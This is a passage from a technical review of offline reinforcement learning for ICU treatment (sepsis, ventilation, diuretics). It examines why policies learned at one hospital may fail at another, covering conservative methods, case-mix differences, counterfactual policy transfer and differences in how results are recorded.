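T is the true probability of each next state and T_D is its frequency in the dataset. V_D is the policy's value computed from the dataset, and the sum runs over all possible next states. When few patients received a treatment, T_D can be far from T by chance.

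T in the formula can also be the target hospital's transition probability. The first term then combines the effect of too little source data with any real difference between the two hospitals. More source data would remove only the effect of the data shortage.

A policy can also lose performance when the mix of patients changes, even if the transitions are identical. Suppose the policy's choice in one starting state loses 30 points. If 1% of patients at the source start in that state, the average loss is 0.3 points, which would be hard to detect in a test on held-out source patients. If 20% of patients at the target start there, the average loss is 6 points. Hospitals plausibly differ in this way. In the OVISS data, for example, the median norepinephrine dose at the onset of shock was about five times as high in eICU-CRD as at the California hospitals, so a high dose that is rare in the California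 records could be ordinary elsewhere.

### How small differences in transitions add up

The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities is the largest difference between them in the probability of any event. If values lie between 0 and 1, as survival probabilities do, replacing one set of transition probabilities with the other for a single step changes the expected value by at most this distance. Suppose the distance between two hospitals' transition probabilities is never more than 0.02, a stay has 20 steps, and the starting patients, policy and reward are the same at both hospitals.

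Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, compare a learned model of patients with reality by swapping one step at a time, and the same argument works for two hospitals. Let Wⱼ be the policy's value if the first j steps follow the target's transitions and the rest follow the source's. W₀ is then the value at the source and W₂₀ the value at the target. Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ in a single step, so they are at most 0.02 apart. Adding up the 20 swaps gives the bound:

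|V_target − V_source| = |W₂₀ − W₀| ≤ 20 × 0.02 = 0.4

Under this bound, survival of 80% at the source could fall to 40% at the target. Pairing a patient from each hospital gives a slightly tighter limit. The pairing can be done so that both patients take the same step with a probability of at least 0.98. They then share the whole 20-step course with a probability of at least 0.98²⁰, or 0.67, so the values differ by at most 0.33. The difference would reach this limit if nobody died at the source and patients at the target had a 2% risk of death at every step, because 33% of them would then die.

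Real hospitals are unlikely to differ in such a damaging way, so the bound is often loose. Most differences in transitions move patients between states with fairly similar prospects. If the 2% of patients affected at each step went to states where survival was 10 percentage points lower, the probability of survival would fall by 0.002 per step and by at most 0.04 over the whole stay. Some differences will also improve outcomes at the target hospital and offset others. The bound also uses the largest distance at every step, even if it occurs in a state that few patients enter.

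The bound also applies to the policy's value, not to its advantage over local clinicians. If all patients at the target hospital face the same extra risk, whoever chooses their doses, the policy's value falls but its advantage may hardly change.

It would be hard to check whether the distance between two real hospitals is as small as 0.02. Measuring the difference in a single transition probability near one half, with a margin of error of 0.02, takes about 4,800 records of the relevant state and treatment at each hospital, and many state-treatment pairs in the sepsis example above had about four.

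### Methods that keep a policy close to the data

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* calls conservatism the field's dominant design principle. Conservative methods assume the worst, to some degree, about treatments that the data support poorly, but they differ in how they do so.

**Conservative Q-learning (CQL)** adds a penalty to the usual error in the Q-learning update, and the algorithm minimizes the sum:

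α × average of [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_recorded)] + average of [Q(s, a_recorded) − r − γ max Q(s′, a′)]²

The logarithm of the summed exponentials is close to the largest Q in the state, so minimizing it lowers the Q of whichever treatment currently looks best. The term after it raises the Q of the treatment that the clinician gave. If a treatment has a high Q but no records, the first term lowers its Q and the second does not offset this. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, the resulting estimate of a policy's value is no higher than its true value.

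The size of the underestimate depends on how far the policy departs from the clinicians' choices. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives it as the Pearson χ² divergence between the policy's and the clinicians' treatment probabilities, if the estimates have no other error. For a policy that always gives one treatment in a state, where clinicians gave it with probability p, this is 1/p − 1. The underestimate is therefore 1 unit for a dose that clinicians chose half the time and 49 units for a dose they chose 2% of the time.

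**Implicit Q-learning (IQL)** never estimates the value of an unrecorded treatment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) replaces the maximum with an expectile, a kind of average that leans toward the better outcomes. It fits V(s) to the recorded treatments by minimizing:

|τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q(s, a_recorded) − V(s)

The expression 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.8, treatments with estimated values above V(s) get four times the weight of those below it. Suppose nine in ten patients in a state received a treatment with an estimated value of 60, and the tenth received one with an estimate of 100. The expectile is about 72, compared with a mean of 64 and a maximum of 100, so a rarely used treatment whose estimate is too high by chance has only a limited effect. The algorithm then obtains a policy by imitating the recorded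 treatments, giving more weight to those with a high Q(s, a) − V(s).

**Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ)** limits which treatments the policy can choose. In each state, the version for a fixed list of treatments excludes any that clinicians gave less than a set fraction as often as the most common one, then picks the treatment with the highest Q from the rest. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), which introduced this version, found that it beat earlier methods on several Atari video games. The original BCQ paper also proved that, if each treatment always has the same result in a given state, the constrained policy does at least as well as the behavior policy from any state in the data. The proof does not cover patients, because the same treatment can have different results in the same state.

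A cruder approach is to delete combinations of settings that never occur in the data. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for a ventilation policy, cutting 26,880 possible combinations to 1,870. This removes pairings that clinicians avoid, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen.

**Density and uncertainty penalties** make unfamiliar situations less rewarding. Tumay and colleagues first learn a model that generates imaginary patient courses, and then reduce the model's predicted reward r̂ when a course enters territory that is rare in the data:

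r̃ = r̂ − λ tanh(max(log p₀ − log p(s′, a), 0))

Here p is the estimated density of the next state and treatment in the records, and p₀ is a threshold. The penalty is zero when p is above p₀ and rises toward λ as p falls below it. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) adds a similar penalty to IQL, based on the average distance to the ten nearest records. EDAC instead trains several networks and lowers the value where they disagree. Yu and colleagues keep the CQL penalty but multiply it by exp(βu), where u measures the network's uncertainty about the patient's recent history.

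Tumay and colleagues prove that a policy's true value is at least its penalized value minus

(γ c ε_model + λ ε_density + ε_reward) / (1 − γ), with c = r_max / (1 − γ).

The three ε terms are the error in the patient model that the density penalty does not capture, the error in the density estimate, and the error in the predicted reward. If γ is 0.99, a model error of 0.01 alone subtracts 99 r_max from the guaranteed value, and the highest possible value is 100 r_max. The guarantee shows which errors matter but is too loose to certify a policy.

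### Clinical results with cautious methods

An early sepsis study shows the intended effect of caution. *A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues, 2022) compared CQL with an ordinary deep Q-network on MIMIC-III. Doctors often gave high vasopressor doses to the sickest patients, who were a small group. CQL also recommended high doses for these patients, while the ordinary network recommended low ones. The paper did not estimate the value of either policy.

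*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Wiens and colleagues, 2025) combined several precautions in a procedure called PROP-RL. The study examined loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, in 36,570 stays at Michigan Medicine. The policy decided once a day whether to give the drug. It used BCQ and a pessimistic model that steers away from uncertain combinations of state and treatment. It also left the decision to clinicians in 36 of its 60 states, where the choice seemed to make little difference to the outcome. It recommended what most clinicians did in 22 states and the opposite in only two.

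The researchers trained the policy on admissions from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 admissions from 2019. Estimated mortality was 5.7% under the policy and 6.2% under the clinicians, a reduction of 0.52 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 1.05), so the benefit for patients overall is uncertain. Among stays that included one of the two states where the policy disagreed with most clinicians, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, a reduction of 1.58 points (0.38 to 2.75). The test did not measure how the policy would perform at other hospitals.

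When PROP-RL was tested without its rule of leaving unimportant decisions to clinicians, no version of the policy resembled actual care closely enough for a usable evaluation, even though BCQ and the pessimistic model were still in place. Caution about individual treatments also did not make up for an unreliable definition of the states. With the rule in place but only one split of the data and one definition of the states, the worst version had an estimated mortality of 7.5%, higher than the clinicians'.

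Yousuf and colleagues measured how much value a ventilation policy gains by moving away from past practice. They pooled 12,572 patients from MIMIC-IV, eICU and the Swiss archive HiRID, and held back 20% of the data for testing. Closeness in the table is the average log-likelihood of the policy's settings under a model of the recorded settings, so values nearer zero here mean closer agreement with the data.

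| Policy | Estimated value | Closeness to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | – |
| IQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| CQL | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

Policies with higher estimated values were further from the data. Some of the extra value may be real, but the estimates are also least reliable far from the data, so we can't tell which policy is best by ranking them on estimated value. Yousuf and colleagues thought clinicians would be most likely to adopt IQL. They also found that comparing the overall spread of breath volumes, a common check, can miss the problem. EDAC's spread looked similar to the clinicians', but a closer analysis showed that EDAC gave volumes that were unusual for the particular patient and the other settings.

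Even a cautious policy can lead to treatments that are rare in the data, because many policies recommend a range, such as a fluid volume of 180–530 mL, and leave the exact amount to the clinician. When Yousuf and colleagues replaced the IQL settings with the most common value in each range, closeness fell from −0.38 to −35.99, and with a random value from each range it fell to −2,453. Clinicians would choose more sensibly than at random, but if those at a new hospital usually use a different part of the range, patients there may receive treatments that the source data hardly cover.

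Two studies from 2026 tested density penalties on clinical tasks. On MIMIC-III sepsis data, Wanjari's penalty raised agreement with clinicians in the last few steps of a stay from 75.0% to 86.4%, but agreement over the whole stay fell from 68.7% to 64.2%. Neither figure estimates survival. Tumay and colleagues used a learned simulator to test policies for weaning patients off a heart pump, scoring patient stability, successful weaning and abrupt changes of pump setting. No method was best on all three. Their results also suggest that a density penalty's usefulness depends on how well the density model identifies unfamiliar states and treatments. Two of their five density models imposed almost no penalty during training, and the resulting policies kept patients less stable.

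### Whether caution solves the hospital problem

Yu and colleagues come closest to testing cautious policies on patients from a different hospital, though only in simulation. They trained ventilation policies on 11,585 Boston patients from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. They ran the policies on 98 "digital twins", simulated patients whose lungs and blood gases they calibrated with data from University Hospital Aachen in Germany. A policy met the safety limits if it kept oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak airway pressure within set ranges.

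| Policy | Estimated value on Boston records | Met safety limits on the twins |
|---|---|---|
| Boston clinicians | 0.46 | 43.9% |
| Deep Q-network without caution | Not reported | 22.5% |
| BCQ | 0.63 | 41.8% |
| CQL | 0.79 | 34.7% |
| CQL weighted by uncertainty | 0.87 | 48.0% |

All three cautious policies met the limits more often than the incautious network. But BCQ and ordinary CQL met them less often than the clinicians, even though both had clearly outperformed the clinicians in the estimates from Boston records. CQL also had a higher estimated value than BCQ but did worse on the twins.

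Of the 98 twins, the uncertainty-weighted policy met the limits in 47, the clinicians in 43, ordinary CQL in 34 and the incautious network in 22. The uncertainty-weighted policy and ordinary CQL differ from the clinicians by four and nine twins, which could easily be due to chance. The incautious network's gap of 21 twins is much more convincing. Yu and colleagues had no twins calibrated to Boston patients, so the results can't show how much of any shortfall came from the change of hospital and how much from the simulator.

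In the same study, cautious learning also preserved the treatment habits in the training data. Boston clinicians usually kept the pressure that remains in the lungs after breathing out at 5–10 cmH₂O, while those in Aachen set it between 9 and 13 cmH₂O more than half the time. On the Aachen twins, the uncertainty-weighted policy still chose settings much like those of the Boston clinicians, because its training rewards that similarity whether or not Boston's habits suit patients in Aachen.

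The CQL penalty has the same limitation. Suppose source clinicians gave a high dose to 2% of patients in some state, and target clinicians give it to half because their patients need it. The penalty for that dose is 49 units when calculated from the source's records, but would be 1 unit if calculated from the target's. A standard dose that source clinicians gave to nearly everyone incurs almost no penalty, even if it harms patients at the target. Yousuf and colleagues warn that, even within a single dataset, a cautious policy may still recommend an unsafe treatment if clinicians sometimes gave it.

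CQL's guarantee weakens in the same way. If CQL guarantees that a policy has a value of at least 0.80 at the source, and the hospitals differ by up to 0.02 per step over 20 steps, the guaranteed value at the target is only 0.47. More cautious training on the source data can't close this gap, because the source records contain no information about the target's transitions. Robust optimization addresses this by planning for a range of possible hospitals.

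Caution helps when the two hospitals have similar patients and transitions, because a policy that stays close to well-supported treatments will make fewer extrapolation errors at both. It is likely to help most with patients who were rare at the source hospital but respond to treatment like the others, since an incautious policy might give them an extreme dose. A system that flags unfamiliar patients could also leave their treatment to clinicians.

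PROP-RL's rule of leaving some decisions to clinicians may transfer better than a penalty. CQL and BCQ keep a policy close to what the source hospital's clinicians did, whereas a policy that makes no recommendation leaves the choice to doctors at the target hospital, so dosing errors learned from the source data can't affect that decision. But the source data also determine which decisions count as unimportant, and a diuretic that made little difference in Michigan could matter more at a hospital with more heart failure patients. Zhao concludes that a claim of transfer needs evidence from the new site on coverage and on whether the model's predictions match what happens there.

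## How differences between patient populations change the best treatment

Hospitals differ in their case mix, the proportions of different kinds of patients they treat. If the target hospital's patients are sicker than the source hospital's, fewer of them will survive under any policy, but the policy from the source hospital may still be the best one available. The problem is more serious when patients who look the same in the records need different treatments at the two hospitals.

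### When a change in case mix does no harm

Suppose the state contains everything that affects how patients respond, and the source data cover every state well. A policy's value at a hospital is then an average over the states in which patients start:

V = Σ d₀(s) V(s)

The best policy has the highest possible V(s) in every state. A different starting-state distribution d₀ changes the weight of each state in the average of V(s), but no other policy can have a higher average under any weights.

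*Learning Optimal Distributionally Robust Individualized Treatment Rules* (2020) gives the argument for the case of one choice between two treatments. Let C(x) be the expected outcome under the first treatment minus that under the second for patients with characteristics x, and let d(x) be +1 if a rule chooses the first and −1 if it chooses the second. For any nonnegative weights w(x), which represent a new case mix, the average of w(x)C(x)d(x) is at most the average of w(x)|C(x)|. A rule that chooses the better treatment for each x reaches this limit whatever the weights are.

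That argument assumes that a policy can choose a treatment separately for each x, which simple rules cannot do. Suppose a drug lowers survival by 2 percentage points in patients with low lactate, raises it by 6 points at medium lactate and lowers it by 4 points at high lactate, and the rule must treat everyone above some lactate threshold. At a source hospital where 30% of patients have low lactate, 50% medium and 20% high, the best rule treats the medium and high groups and raises overall survival by 0.5 × 6 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.2 points. If the medium and high shares are swapped at the target hospital, the same rule lowers survival by 0.8 points, and treating nobody would be better. A rule that could treat only the medium group would be best at both hospitals.

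Sorting patients into groups imposes a similar restriction, because the AI Clinician recommends one dose for everyone in a group, even if the recorded variables distinguish patients who need different doses. The best dose for a group depends on its mix of patients, which may vary by hospital. Smaller groups would reduce this problem but leave fewer records of each treatment in each group, making extrapolation errors more likely.

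### A drug that helps one type of patient and harms another

A more flexible policy does not help if the records lack the variable that distinguishes the patient types. Suppose a drug raises survival from 0.80 to 0.90 in type A patients and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.60 in type B patients, and nobody records the type. Type B patients make up 10% of patients at the source hospital and 80% at the target hospital.

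| Policy | Survival at source | Survival at target |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Treat no one | 0.795 | 0.76 |
| Treat type A only, if the type were known | 0.885 | 0.78 |

An algorithm trained on the source hospital's records will correctly learn that treating everyone there is better than treating no one. At the target hospital, that policy lowers survival by 10 percentage points compared with treating no one. If p is the proportion of type B patients, the drug's average effect on survival is 0.10 − 0.25p, so treating no one becomes the better choice when p exceeds 40%. If both hospitals recorded each patient's type, the same policy would be best at both.

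Neither more source data nor a randomized trial at the source would prevent the error, because 0.87 is the true survival rate of treated patients there. Conservative learning would not help either. If source clinicians gave the drug to half their patients, both choices would be well represented in the data, and a method such as CQL would penalize them equally. In the records, the changed case mix looks like a change in transitions. Patients with the same recorded state and the same treatment survive 87% of the time at one hospital and 66% at the other, although the drug affects each type of patient the same way at both.

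According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), standard methods usually assume that everyone with the same recorded history has the same response and transition probabilities. Two such patients therefore get the same treatment, even if lasting, unmeasured differences between them would lead to different long-run responses.

Patient records often contain information that helps identify a patient's type. Suppose a blood marker is raised in 80% of type B patients and 10% of type A patients. At the source, 47% of patients with a raised marker are type B, which is above the 40% threshold, so the best policy withholds the drug from them. Only 2% of those with a normal marker are type B, so the policy gives them the drug. At the target, however, 47% of patients with a normal marker are type B, so they should not get the drug. The source policy gives it to them anyway,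 but survival at the target is 0.754, only 0.6 percentage points below the best achievable with the marker. An informative marker can therefore remove most of the loss, even though the best treatment for patients with a normal marker still differs between the hospitals.

### A simulated transfer with hidden diabetes

*Counterfactually Guided Policy Transfer in Clinical Settings* (Killian, Ghassemi and Joshi, 2020) reports the most direct experiment on this problem. It uses a sepsis simulator in which patients have a heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level, each sorted into a few ranges. At each step, a policy chooses any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, which gives eight options. A patient goes home if all their vital signs are normal and they are off treatment, and dies if three vital signs are abnormal. The policy receives a reward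 of +1 when a patient goes home and −1 when a patient dies.

Diabetic patients are harder to treat in the simulator because their glucose varies more randomly after treatment. The learning algorithms were given patients' glucose levels but not whether they had diabetes. The source hospital had 10,000 patient courses of up to 20 steps each, and 10% of the courses were from diabetic patients. The target hospital had 2,000 courses, and the researchers varied its diabetic share from 0 to 100% in 10-point increments. The simulated clinicians at both hospitals knew who had diabetes and followed the best policy for the simulator, but chose a random treatment 15% of the time.

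Killian and colleagues tested each policy on 5,000 new simulated courses, which gave its true average reward. They also estimated that reward by weighted importance sampling (WIS). At a target with 80% diabetic patients, the results were:

| Policy | True reward | WIS estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from the target's 2,000 courses alone | −0.74 | 0.64 |
| Learned from both hospitals' courses, pooled | −0.48 | 0.98 |
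| Source policy, unadapted | −0.39 | 0.59 |
| Learned at the target, but kept close to the source policy | −0.34 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus generated courses based on target data | −0.21 | 0.77 |
| Full transfer method, which also uses source transitions | −0.15 | 0.73 |
| Imitation of the target's clinicians | −0.21 | 0.98 |
| Learned at the target with diabetes recorded | −0.09 | 0.90 |
| The target's simulated clinicians | 0.15 | – |

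A reward of −0.39 means that deaths outnumbered discharges by about 39 per 100 patients. Transfer does not account for all of this loss, since average reward tended to fall as the diabetic share rose. The unadapted policy also did much better than one learned only from the target's data. When local data are scarce, a policy from a hospital with a different case mix can be better than one learned locally.

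All eight learned policies did worse than the simulated clinicians, but WIS estimated that all eight did better. Studies that rely on WIS could therefore report that a policy outperforms clinicians at a new hospital when it would do harm. The experiment put learned policies at a disadvantage because the simulated clinicians were close to optimal and used information that the algorithms lacked. Real clinicians may be easier to outperform, but the WIS errors were large enough to justify caution about its estimates.

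Recording diabetes raised the reward of a policy learned at the target from −0.74 to −0.09. The clinicians still scored higher, at 0.15, which suggests that hidden diabetes was not the only problem and that 2,000 courses were too few even with a complete record. The missing variable also affected imitation, as a policy that copied the clinicians' choices without knowing who had diabetes scored −0.21.

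### How counterfactually guided policy transfer works

The full method, counterfactually guided policy transfer, uses both the source's policy and its transition probabilities to make up for the shortage of target data. Killian and colleagues first generate courses for the target's patients under treatments they did not receive. They model the next state as

s′ = the state j with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ

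where pⱼ is the probability of state j under the given treatment, and gⱼ is a random number representing everything else that influenced this patient at this step. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, each state comes up with exactly the probability pⱼ. For a recorded step, the algorithm draws values of g that are consistent with what happened, keeps them fixed, substitutes the probabilities for a different treatment and finds the new largest value.

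Suppose the only outcomes are survival and death, and 60% of patients in a state survive under one treatment and 80% under another. In this model, anyone who survived under the first treatment would also have survived under the second. A patient who died under the first would have had a 50% chance of surviving under the second, because the additional survivors, 20% of all patients in that state, must come from the 40% who died under the first.

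This property, called counterfactual stability, means that a patient's outcome can change to another only if the new treatment makes that other outcome relatively more likely. Records cannot confirm it, because nobody observes the same patient under both treatments. It also fails in the two-type drug example, where at least 15% of type B patients die with the drug but would have survived without it. Because the drug raises overall survival at the source from 0.795 to 0.87, the model would imply that there are no such patients. Killian and colleagues prove that their method preserves stability but acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold when diabetes is hidden, which is the case they test.

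Source data enter when the algorithm draws g. At the target with 80% diabetic patients, it used the source's transition probabilities for 20% of the draws and the target's for the rest. It then estimated the target's transitions by giving 70% of the weight to the recorded courses and 30% to the generated ones. Finally, it chose the treatment in each state that maximized

λ log ν(a | s) + (1 − λ) log π_source(a | s)

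Here ν is higher for treatments with a higher estimated value at the target, and π_source is the source policy's probability of choosing the treatment. With λ at 0.3, the source policy had more than twice the weight of the local estimate. The algorithm repeated the cycle 50 times.

The method raised the reward from −0.39 for the unadapted policy to −0.15. It tended to keep patients on treatment longer, whereas the policy learned from target data alone stopped treatment early and some patients then deteriorated. When half the target patients were diabetic, the method was only marginally better than the alternatives. With 500 target courses, it did not reliably beat learning from scratch, and its advantage shrank again once the target had plenty of data.

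A hospital would probably gain less than the researchers measured in the experiment. They chose the three weights separately for each target by trying values from 0 to 1 and keeping the ones that gave the highest true reward, which a real hospital cannot observe. The best weights also followed no obvious pattern. The chosen λ was 0.9 when the target had the same 10% diabetic share as the source, 0.1 at 30%, 0.6 at 50% and 0.9 again at 100%, so a hospital could not use the difference in case mix to decide how much to trust the source policy. Imitating the local clinicians, which requires neither source data nor this tuning, came within 0.06 of the full method.

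### Evidence that real patients respond differently

The best treatment can reverse between hospitals, as in the drug example, only if a treatment helps some patients and harms others, and the proportions of these patients differ enough between the hospitals. There is stronger evidence that the proportions differ than that the same treatment helps some patients and harms others.

*Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis* (2019) sorted 20,189 sepsis patients into four types, α, β, γ and δ, using data available soon after arrival at the hospital. Patients with the δ type, marked by high lactate, low blood pressure and signs of liver damage, had a hospital mortality of 32%, compared with 2% for α. The δ share of patients ranged from 5% to 23% across 12 hospitals. The researchers then resampled patients from a trial of early goal-directed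 therapy, a protocol of fluids, vasopressors and other treatments in the first hours of care, to simulate the trial with different proportions of the four types. Changing only these proportions shifted the simulated trial from a more than 33% chance of showing benefit to a more than 60% chance of showing harm.

These figures describe the conclusions of simulated trials, not the size of the effect on survival. Treatment effects differed significantly by type in only one of the three trials. The four types come from ordinary clinical variables, so a flexible policy whose state includes those variables could treat the types differently. It would have more difficulty with types that depend on unmeasured biology.

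*Identification of a hyperinflammatory sepsis phenotype using protein biomarker and clinical data* (DeMerle, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) found such a type in the same trial of early goal-directed therapy. The study combined clinical data with three blood proteins linked to inflammation and clotting, which are not among the usual inputs to sepsis policies. Of 543 patients, 66 (12%) were of a highly inflamed type. Among these patients, 58% of those assigned to the protocol died in hospital within 60 days, compared with 23% of those given usual care. Among all other patients, the rates were 16% and 17%.

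Treatment was randomized, so doctors' choices cannot explain the contrast, but chance might. Only about two thirds of the patients were in the two trial arms compared. The test for a difference between types gave P = 0.05, and the difference was not significant at one year (P = 0.13). A standard severity score did not predict which patients would respond badly to the protocol, so including severity in the state might not be enough to identify them.

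If the estimates are right, the protocol lowered survival by 35 percentage points in the inflamed type and raised it by only 1 point in the others, so usual care would be better on average wherever more than about 3% of patients were inflamed. Unlike in the drug example, hospitals with 5% and 40% inflamed patients would have the same best policy, although the wrong choice would lower survival far more at the second. Differences in treatment response are therefore not enough by themselves to make the best treatment depend on case mix.

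A randomized trial in Zambia found clear harm from a similar protocol. *Effect of an Early Resuscitation Protocol on In-hospital Mortality Among Adults* (Andrews, Semler and colleagues, 2017) compared early fluids, vasopressors and blood transfusion with usual care in adults with sepsis and low blood pressure. JournalFeed's *Better Sepsis Care in Resource-Limited Settings* reports that 48% of patients died under the protocol and 33% under usual care. The protocol group received 3.5 liters of fluid in the first six hours, while the usual-care group received 2 liters. About 90% of the patients had HIV, many were malnourished, and almost none could get a ventilator if fluid made their breathing worse.

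The trial shows that aggressive treatment can be harmful in a population very different from those in the American archives. It does not show how much of the harm was due to differences in the patients and how much to the lack of ventilators. A policy learned from Boston data would be poorly suited to both conditions, because the data contain few comparable patients and the estimated transitions are based on care where ventilators were available.

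Other evidence concerns the individual treatments that these policies choose:

- For fluid, *Representation Learning and Spectral Clustering for the Development and External Validation* found that giving 30 mL per kilogram may go with worse outcomes in certain types of sepsis. The study was observational, so doctors' reasons for giving fluid could account for some of this.
- For blood pressure, *A Multivariate Phenotypical Approach of Sepsis and Septic Shock* describes a study of 360 patients that found five patterns of heart and circulatory function. Intensive care mortality was 50% in patients whose left ventricle pumped poorly and 21% in a group with normal heart function who did not respond to fluid. A policy that sees blood pressure but not heart function may be unable to tell such patients apart.
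- For ventilation, *Identification of Clinical Phenotypes in Septic Patients Presenting With Hypotension* cites work in acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, in which keeping a high pressure in the lungs after each breath helped only a highly inflamed type.

Adding a patient's sepsis type to the state may not solve the problem, because patients with the same type can differ between datasets. *Treatment effect of intravenous high-dose selenium in sepsis phenotypes* applied the α to δ types to another trial and found no difference in long-term mortality between the types. Early mortality in the α type was 20.8%, compared with 5% to 16% in the original work.

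### How much a more personal policy could gain

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from MIMIC-III, estimates how much worse a policy performs when it ignores differences between patients. It fits a separate simulator to each of 770 sepsis patients and compares policies made for one patient, for a cluster of patients with similar simulated responses, and for the whole population. It tests all three on the simulators of patients who were not used to build the cluster and population policies.

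The table gives the average organ failure score (SOFA) after 96 hours, where lower is better. The online method learned by trying treatments on the simulators, and the other three learned from fixed data. Guarded CQL adds another penalty for treatments far from the data.

| Learning method | Test patients | Individual | Cluster | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, fixed treatment times | 70 | 5.63 | 6.61 | 7.34 |
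| Deep Q-network | 10 | 7.81 | 7.74 | 9.34 |
| CQL | 10 | 6.55 | 7.57 | 6.98 |
| Guarded CQL | 10 | 5.82 | 7.00 | 7.06 |

With online learning, the cluster policy recovered about 43% of the gap between the population and individual policies, and it beat the population policy in 71% of patients. Results were less consistent with offline learning, where clustering greatly helped the deep Q-network, made almost no difference to guarded CQL and made CQL worse. A cluster policy learns from patients who are more alike but has only a tenth as much data, so it can lose more from reduced coverage than it gains from more relevant data.

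These gaps probably overstate the benefit of personal treatment. Each simulator has about 50,000 parameters fitted to a single patient's record, so some differences between simulators may be noise that an individual policy learned to exploit. The SOFA score also counts vasopressor use as organ failure, but the simulated state omits blood pressure, so a policy could improve its score by withholding vasopressors without any direct penalty for low blood pressure. Wang and colleagues caution that observational records cannot validate the simulators' responses to treatments the patients never received.

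Hospitals could not use the individual policies as tested, because those policies depend on a model fitted to the patient's whole stay. Assigning a patient to a cluster also required that model. *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data* (2025) instead estimates a hidden variable for each patient from the recorded course and learns policies for all patients together, with a penalty that pulls similar patients toward shared values. Under its assumptions, the shortfall from the best individual policies is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of recorded transitions, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as much data.

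The method is designed for patients who respond to treatment the same way over time. Sepsis patients may not fit that description. *Representation Learning and Spectral Clustering for the Development and External Validation* found that many patients changed type after their initial classification, possibly because of their treatment. A newly admitted patient also has almost no history from which to estimate a hidden variable, yet doctors make many decisions about fluids and vasopressors in the first hours.

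## How recording practices change what the policy sees

If two hospitals treated identical patients identically but recorded their care differently, a policy could still recommend different doses at each, because it works from the record. In the decision process, only the emission function E(o | s) would differ. The wide gap in recorded ventilator use between UPMC and MIMIC-IV in the OVISS data may partly reflect different recording practices.

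### From a blood sample to a number in the state

Lactate builds up in the blood during shock, and sepsis policies commonly include it in the state. Suppose a patient's lactate stays at 2.0 mmol/L until 08:00 and then climbs by 0.5 an hour, reaching 4.0 at noon. At noon, a policy chooses the next dose based on a state that covers the previous four hours. The lactate value in that state depends on when staff took blood, when the result reached the record and how the researchers processed it.

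| Testing and processing | Lactate in the state at noon |
|---|---|
| Tests at 09:00 and 11:00; the state holds their average | 3.0 |
| Tests at 06:00 and 11:30; the second result arrives at 12:15, so the state keeps the first | 2.0 |
| The same two tests, but the archive has only the times of the blood draws | 3.75 |
| No test; researchers fill in the average for all patients, here 1.8 | 1.8 |

None of the four values is the true one. A policy that sorts patients into states, as the AI Clinician does, could place this patient in different states depending on which value it receives, and recommend a different dose in each.

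The error in the third row is easy to miss. The value of 3.75 is closest to the truth, but nobody at the bedside had it at noon. A policy trained on such records learns to rely on results that will not be available when it makes a recommendation. Its performance would drop more at a hospital with a slower laboratory, where more results would be late.

The fix is to include a result in the state only from the time it was on file. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*, did this for written reports when they trained sepsis policies on MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU. They used the time each radiology or microbiology report entered the system, or the charted time if the entry time was missing.

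They also checked whether their policy depended on notes written shortly before a decision. They scored it by fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which estimates a fixed policy's Q-values from the recorded steps, with a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death in hospital. On MIMIC-III, the policy scored 0.679 with all earlier nursing notes, 0.672 without those from the last two hours and 0.645 without those from the last eight. Very recent notes therefore explain little of the score. But filing times don't show what doctors already knew from a phone call or from seeing the patient. Where an archive has only one time for each result, researchers also have to guess the delay.

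### Units, definitions and the TREWScore

Before a hospital can use a policy, someone has to match each of its inputs to something in the local records. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes this work for the TREWScore, which predicts septic shock. Its developers had trained it on MIMIC-II, an older archive from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III. The Dutch team tried to move it to the University Medical Center in Utrecht, using records of 18,013 intensive care stays there and MIMIC-III for comparison.

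The score's developers had started from 54 candidate predictors. Of these, 31 were readily available in Utrecht and seven needed unit conversion. The team constructed 14 from other variables and extracted one from free text. They could not map the last, the time since a patient's first organ dysfunction, because the original paper had not defined it clearly.

Unit errors are harder to detect when the unconverted value is plausible. Utrecht records creatinine in micromoles per liter, but the score uses milligrams per deciliter. A normal value of 88 would be impossible in milligrams per deciliter, so a routine check would catch the error. For urea nitrogen, a value of 20 mmol/L suggests failing kidneys and converts to 56 mg/dL. Without conversion, the score would treat it as 20 mg/dL, which is near the top of the normal range, and a sick patient would look fairly well.

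Converting the values fully corrects a unit error, but differences in definition are harder to correct. Niemantsverdriet and colleagues could not tell whether the bilirubin in the American data was conjugated or unconjugated, or which analyzer and assay had produced it. Conjugated bilirubin is only part of the total, so if a hospital supplied conjugated values to a policy trained on totals, its patients' livers would look healthier than they are.

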